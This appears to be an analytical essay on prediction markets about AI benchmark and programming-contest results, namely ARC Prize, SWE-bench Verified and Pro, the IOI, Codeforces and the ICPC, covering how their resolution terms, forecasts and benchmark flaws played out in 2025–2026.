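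After placing the bet, he noticed that the price hadn't moved when xAI released Grok 4, a strong new model, so he became suspicious and read the terms. His theory about AI progress was reasonable, but the market covered only contest entries, so neither Grok 4 nor any closed model that beat it would count.

Other traders avoided this mistake by asking what counted. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* depended on the score of the entry that won the contest's top-score prize, which goes to the best eligible entry whether or not it reaches 85%. A trader called bens pointed out that the title and description might not match, since a commercial model could score much higher than the winner. Bayesian, who ran the market, confirmed that only open-source entries within the $50 limit counted.

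Bayesian still lost mana on GPT-5. A related market had risen above 50% in anticipation of the model, which then did worse than people had hoped.

The market resolved NO on 5 December 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) announced the results. The winning team, NVARC, had scored 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 per task. Traders had been too optimistic about the contest as well. In Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 Top Score in 2025*, where they bet on the range the score would fall in, the average forecast was at one point 41.5%, and traders gave the range from 20% to 30% a 23% chance.

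The same announcement included much higher scores from systems that could not compete:

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task | Eligible for the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 24% | $0.20 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 | No |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 | No |

A market on whether any AI would reach 50% would therefore have resolved YES. Poetiq's system refined its answers by having the model propose a solution, checking it against the task's examples, and trying again. Poetiq published its code, but the system depended on Google's closed model and cost 150 times as much per task as NVARC's.

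ARC Prize doubted that the commercial scores measured only reasoning. In its tests, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the numbers in the grids by the colours that ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training. ARC Prize thought this was helping models solve the tasks but couldn't tell by how much.

### The 2026 contests

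In March 2026 ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small video games. ARC Prize (2026) describes them as easy and fun for people. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch.

The scores rose within months, though they depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the gain to letting the model keep its earlier reasoning from move to move and compressing its history when it grew too long. ARC Prize's standard harness instead lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with this harness in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September.

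*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December, Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that harness, but 100% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves. The gap was wider for Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 49.8% and 97.5%. A market on whether AI would reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 could resolve either way unless its creator had specified the harness.

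ARC Prize ran contests on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 that year and announced the results on 4 December. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24.03%. All the winning programs were open source and could run offline, so their eligibility was not in question this time.

The best contest entry on ARC-AGI-3, by Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 Grand Prize. Tufa Labs had won a prize halfway through the year with a system that used a small open model to play each game by writing and running Python code. The system's developers found that giving the model hand-made tools made it perform worse.

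### A Grand Prize before 2027

In February 2025, Manifold's *Will the ARC AGI Grand Prize be claimed before January 2027?* was at 45%, while a market on the prize being claimed "by end of 2026" was at 63%, even though the deadlines are the same. A trader could have spent Ṁ0.82, buying YES in the first for Ṁ0.45 and NO in the second for Ṁ0.37, and collected Ṁ1 if both markets resolved the same way. That is a 22% return, but the trade would have tied up mana for almost two years, and the first market had only 45 traders.

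The creator later added detailed terms. The market resolves YES if, before 1 January 2027, ARC Prize publicly announces and awards any portion of what the terms call the $1 million Grand Prize. The winning entry must score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-2 or an official successor during a contest. If the test or the threshold changes, resolution depends on the first binding public commitment to pay "the prize labelled the ARC Grand Prize", or on the payment itself.

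The price on Manifold was 55% by 16 December 2025, shortly after ARC Prize promised to repeat the ARC-AGI-2 contest and said the remaining accuracy gap was mainly an engineering problem. It was 46% by 7 February 2026 and 45% by 17 June, the latest price available.

That spring a trader bet on NO and put the chance of YES at about 12%. The best eligible score was 24%, which left 61 points to gain in eight months, and even the best commercial model, with no limit on computing power, had reached about 77%. The trader also thought the launch of ARC-AGI-3 meant the organisers expected the older prize to go unclaimed. The trader summarised the scores fairly but extrapolated from a contest that had run only once on the new tasks.

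It also overlooked a change in the prize itself. An early draft of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the rules for 2026, said that the contest was in its final year and that the Grand Prize would go to the top score, however low. In the version that replaced it, ARC Prize offered a "Grand Prize" of $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution and a separate $150,000 bonus for reaching 85%. Under either version, someone would win a Grand Prize in 2026.

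If the top score had been 60%, the market's terms would have conflicted. The main rule required 85%, but the clause about changes seemed to require only that ARC Prize commit to paying something called the Grand Prize. It had arguably done that by publishing its rules. The market's price of 45% in June suggests few traders read the clause that way.

Chen's score removed most of the difficulty in resolving the market. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, while the four teams above 85% shared the bonus. The terms point to YES because the winner had passed 85% in an official contest and the prize's name matched the terms. A NO bettor could still object that $275,000 for a write-up is not a portion of a $1 million prize for accuracy.

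## Coding benchmarks and programming contests

SWE-bench Verified became a standard coding test in AI companies' announcements. Unlike the ARC Prize, which gave each entry one official score, it is run by several organisations with their own software and rules. One model can therefore have scores several points apart, and the outcome of a market on the test depends partly on whose score its creator uses.

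### How the test scores a fix

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each a real problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. By Willison's count, nearly half come from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model gets the original report and the code as it was before the human fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem.

A program then runs two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other passes on the old code and should still pass after the fix if nothing else has broken. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass. The benchmark is called "Verified" because OpenAI had three programmers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older version and kept 500.

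The scaffold around the model affects the score. SWE-bench's official site has a full leaderboard for systems of any design, including ones that make several attempts and review them before submitting one. It also has a "bash-only" leaderboard, where every model works in the same simple loop with only a command line. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on the bash-only leaderboard and 80.9% in Anthropic's own tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly after Epoch upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

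Some organisations also leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their computers. One Manifold trader called the benchmark low quality because OpenAI reported scores on only 477 tasks, but leaving out tasks usually changes scores little. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks and calculates that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's bash-only score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Repeated attempts matter much more. A model that fixes a certain bug one time in three has a 1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87% chance of fixing it at least once in five independent attempts. Under a rule called pass@5, the task counts as solved if any of the five attempts passes the hidden tests. A programmer using the model would have no hidden tests to help choose among the five candidate fixes. OpenAI's o3 had a reported score of 71.7% in December 2024, but *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) did not count it because it was the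 best of five attempts.

In the summer of 2024, Pfau, who created the ARC markets, guessed that 66% of Manifold's AI questions were significantly ambiguous, enough to shift his own probability by more than 10%. His guess for Metaculus was 33%, and he thought fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets were contentious. As an example, he cited benchmark questions that don't specify whether a system may search the web or take a majority vote over many attempts, but he said most of the ambiguities he had in mind were worse.

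He proposed a feed of well-defined questions, curated by Manifold's users. They could vote on whether a question was clear, or Manifold could track requests for clarification and give a badge to creators with none outstanding. He thought it would be quite easy to halve the rate of ambiguity but hard to get it down to 5%. The 66% figure is one trader's impression, not a count, although he had mana at stake. Two of his three largest bets at the time depended heavily on details that the creators had not specified.

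### The best score of 2025

Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* was written much more carefully than the questions Pfau complained about. The question was copied from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025, and AI Digest's figure decided the result. The terms banned pass@k, the general name for rules like pass@5. They also capped computing costs at what a human would earn for the same work, and allowed a score to be adjusted or disqualified if training on the tasks had substantially raised it.

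Traders bet on six ranges:

| Best score | Price on 12 February 2025 | Price by 29 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 53–60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 60–70% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 70–75% | 8% | 3% |
| 75–85% | 24% | 59% |
| 85–90% | 29% | 31% |
| 90–100% | 29% | 5% |

The February prices come from the sweepstakes version, which Manifold paid out at market prices when it shut down cash betting. They are rough because that version had only 15 traders, one of whom complained that people could "only bet pennies".

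In February, traders put the chance of a score of 85% or more at 58%, but others were already posting reasons for doubt. The top score on the official leaderboard had jumped from 54.2% to 62.2% in December and then almost stopped rising. One trader thought 75% was at most a couple of months of engineering away, and that the result would depend on how many of the tasks were faulty. The trader thought the best score would probably pass 90% if 3% of the tasks were faulty, but probably not if 7% were.

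Anthropic reported the year's best score, 80.9%, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November. AI Digest's survey used that figure, so the winning range was 75–85%. The choice of leaderboard did not affect the outcome, because the bash-only score of 76.8% falls in the same range.

A rival market, Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench Verified score in 2025?*, relied on companies' announcements. Its ranges included 70–84% and 85–95%, which left no place for a score of 84.5%. Probably around July, traders gave the higher range a 54% chance. In the autumn, one trader pointed out that the best score had risen only from about 71% to 74% since o3, and saw no reason to expect "a magical 11% leap" in three months. The actual gain was about seven points.

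### Forecasts that were too high

The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 88%, seven points too high. Ten forecasters did worse on *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025), a Metaculus question from Harvard's AI Safety Student Team. Their median in February was 94.2%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 90.5% to 96.9%. An earlier group of five on Metaculus had a median of 79.8%, which was almost exactly right, but a group that small could easily have been lucky.

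*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in April 2025, predicted a score of 85% by the middle of that year. A later self-assessment, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put the best actual score at 74.5%. The prediction started from a score of 72%, so it implied a gain of 13 points, but the actual gain was 2.5.

Part of that error may come from *AI 2027*'s starting point, which looks like o3's best-of-five score. Under AI Digest's rules, the best score at the end of 2024 was about 62%, so single-attempt scores rose quickly, by about 12 points, in the same period. The starting point in *AI 2027* apparently already included much of that gain.

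Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes several reasons survey respondents gave for expecting high scores. They said that coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were working specifically to raise this score, and that benchmark scores tend to rise quickly from middling to nearly perfect. Epoch AI thought these arguments were broadly right and found it slightly puzzling that scores had stopped near 80%. The models it had tested could collectively solve 87% of the tasks.

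Forecasters expected too much here, but the same respondents underestimated AI elsewhere. They predicted 62% on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and the result was 82%. They predicted $16 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, about half the actual figure. Even on SWE-bench Verified, they were only a few months early. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% in April 2026, and by June Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, listed Claude Mythos at 93.9%.

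### The informatics Olympiad

Traders were slow to notice what AI had already done in programming contests. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a contest for secondary-school students, who have five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. About one contestant in twelve wins gold. In Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*, traders bet on whether an AI would match that standard before 2026, and the price was 84% by the end of January 2025.

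In February OpenAI published a paper reporting that o3 had achieved a gold-level score on the 2024 problems. Manifold's market resolved according to a Metaculus question, qumeric's *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), which resolved to 3 February 2025. The median Metaculus forecast had been 28 November 2025, almost ten months later.

The Manifold market did not resolve YES until 18 April. The person who posted the paper there was disappointed that apparently nobody had noticed. Six days earlier, a version with a 2027 deadline and 87 traders was still at 86%, although it followed the same Metaculus question. Anyone who had read the paper could have bought YES shares for Ṁ0.86 that were almost certain to pay Ṁ1.

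The result counted only because the creator had changed the rules. An earlier version required developers to publish the AI before the contest, which would have excluded o3 because OpenAI announced it after the 2024 IOI. The new version required only that the AI had not trained on the contest's problems. The creator offered to compensate anyone who wanted to reverse a trade. Christiano's terms for the mathematics Olympiad would have excluded such a test.

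By 22 July 2025, Manifold's market on gold medals in several Olympiads showed informatics as resolved YES, although the 2025 IOI had not yet taken place. The evidence in the comments was a sentence about o3's gold on the 2024 problems, from the same OpenAI paper. The market's terms required gold "before the end of 2025" without saying which year's contest, so the decision was defensible.

OpenAI entered a group of general-purpose models in the online track of the 2025 IOI and got a gold-level score, behind only five of the 330 human contestants. It kept to the students' limits of five hours and 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad*.

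The science Olympiads in that market were harder to judge because some include laboratory work. The creator at first thought they were pen-and-paper exams. After traders corrected him, he agreed to accept an AI that designed the experiments and directed a human assistant. By February 2026, Manifold's price for each remaining Olympiad had fallen to 7% or less.

### Codeforces and the ICPC

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests and rates contestants by their results against one another, as in chess. At the end of 2024, the best human rating was 3985 and o3's was 2727. To resolve YES, Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* required an AI company to announce and verify a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025. Its probability was 69% by 9 January, with only three traders, and 42% by the end of the month. In April, traders in Manifold's *Top score on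 codeforces by an AI model* gave a 72% chance of a rating of 4000 or more, but by 12 July the first market had fallen to 25%.

The lower price was more sensible. In September the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge put models like GPT-5 at the level of the best humans but estimated that at least a few dozen people were still ahead. The market would resolve YES only if a company announced that its model had passed all of them in the last three months of the year, and NO otherwise.

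Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* also used Codeforces, but capped computing costs at $80 per contest and required a fully automated agent that entered contests through the site. Each year's answer was the percentage of people the best such agent outperformed. In June 2025 the creator added that a year with no qualifying agent would resolve to 0%. People who bet on high ability could therefore receive nothing even if a company had a superhuman model but kept it off Codeforces.

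AI beat every human team at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals that September, but Manifold seems to have had no market on it. The contest gives university teams five hours to solve 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the final scoreboard from ICPC (2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission, according to a statement by OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad quoted in Willison (2025).

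Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, a result Lin and Cheng (2025) described as gold-medal level in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*. One was problem C, which none of the top three human teams solved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*, OpenAI said an official judge had evaluated its submissions in parallel with the students'.

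Traders had been more cautious about another contest, the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. Four days before the 2025 event, a Manifold market on whether AI would beat the humans there stood at 25%. An OpenAI model came second to the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak in the division for open-ended problems. A year later OpenAI won both divisions, and its system solved five problems in the division for exact solutions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*.

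### A benchmark retired while markets were open

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other companies to do the same. It had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

The tests often required details that were not in the task description. In one case they required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix failed if the programmer chose another name. Other tests checked for extra features. One task described a single error in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other errors that the human programmer had fixed at the same time.

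OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task, and all three sometimes reproduced the human fix or exact wording from the task description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given little more than a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a parameter that appears in Django's later release notes but not in the task.

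The 82 flawed tasks are 16% of the benchmark, more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. If they were all impossible, no model could score above about 84%. The 2025 results are consistent with that limit, but the 93.9% listed for Claude Mythos would require passing about 50 of the flawed tasks. Either many of them can be solved by a good guess, or the model had seen the answers, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

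A fix that passes the tests also may not be good enough to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the people who maintain these projects would reject roughly half of the fixes that passed. METR noted that the AI systems, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Other companies kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. *SWE-bench Verified*, from There's AI For That, lists results from Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba from after OpenAI's announcement or the weeks before it, the latest from May 2026. But attention was moving to SWE-bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified. By 9 May, traders in Manifold's *Top SWE-Bench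 Pro score by Jan 1, 2027?* expected a top score of 86%, about twice the best score when the market opened.

Traders on the older test now had to consider whether anyone would still publish scores on it. By 9 May, traders in Manifold's *In what year will AI achieve a score of 95% or higher* put the chance of it happening in 2026 at 82%, though there were only eight of them. Claude Mythos was five or six tasks short of that mark. If nobody reports a score of at least 95%, the market resolves N/A after 2032 and traders get their mana back.

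Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?* has stricter rules. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, a trader asked what would happen if the benchmark was discontinued or substantially changed. The creator answered that a score on a renamed or significantly updated version would not count and the market would resolve NO, but did not say what would happen if Anthropic never published a score. In March an automated trader bought YES at 36%, allowing a 10–15% chance that a change to the benchmark would decide the market. It put Sonnet 5's existing score at 82.1% without giving a source. The price was 52% by 19 April and 61% by 9 May.
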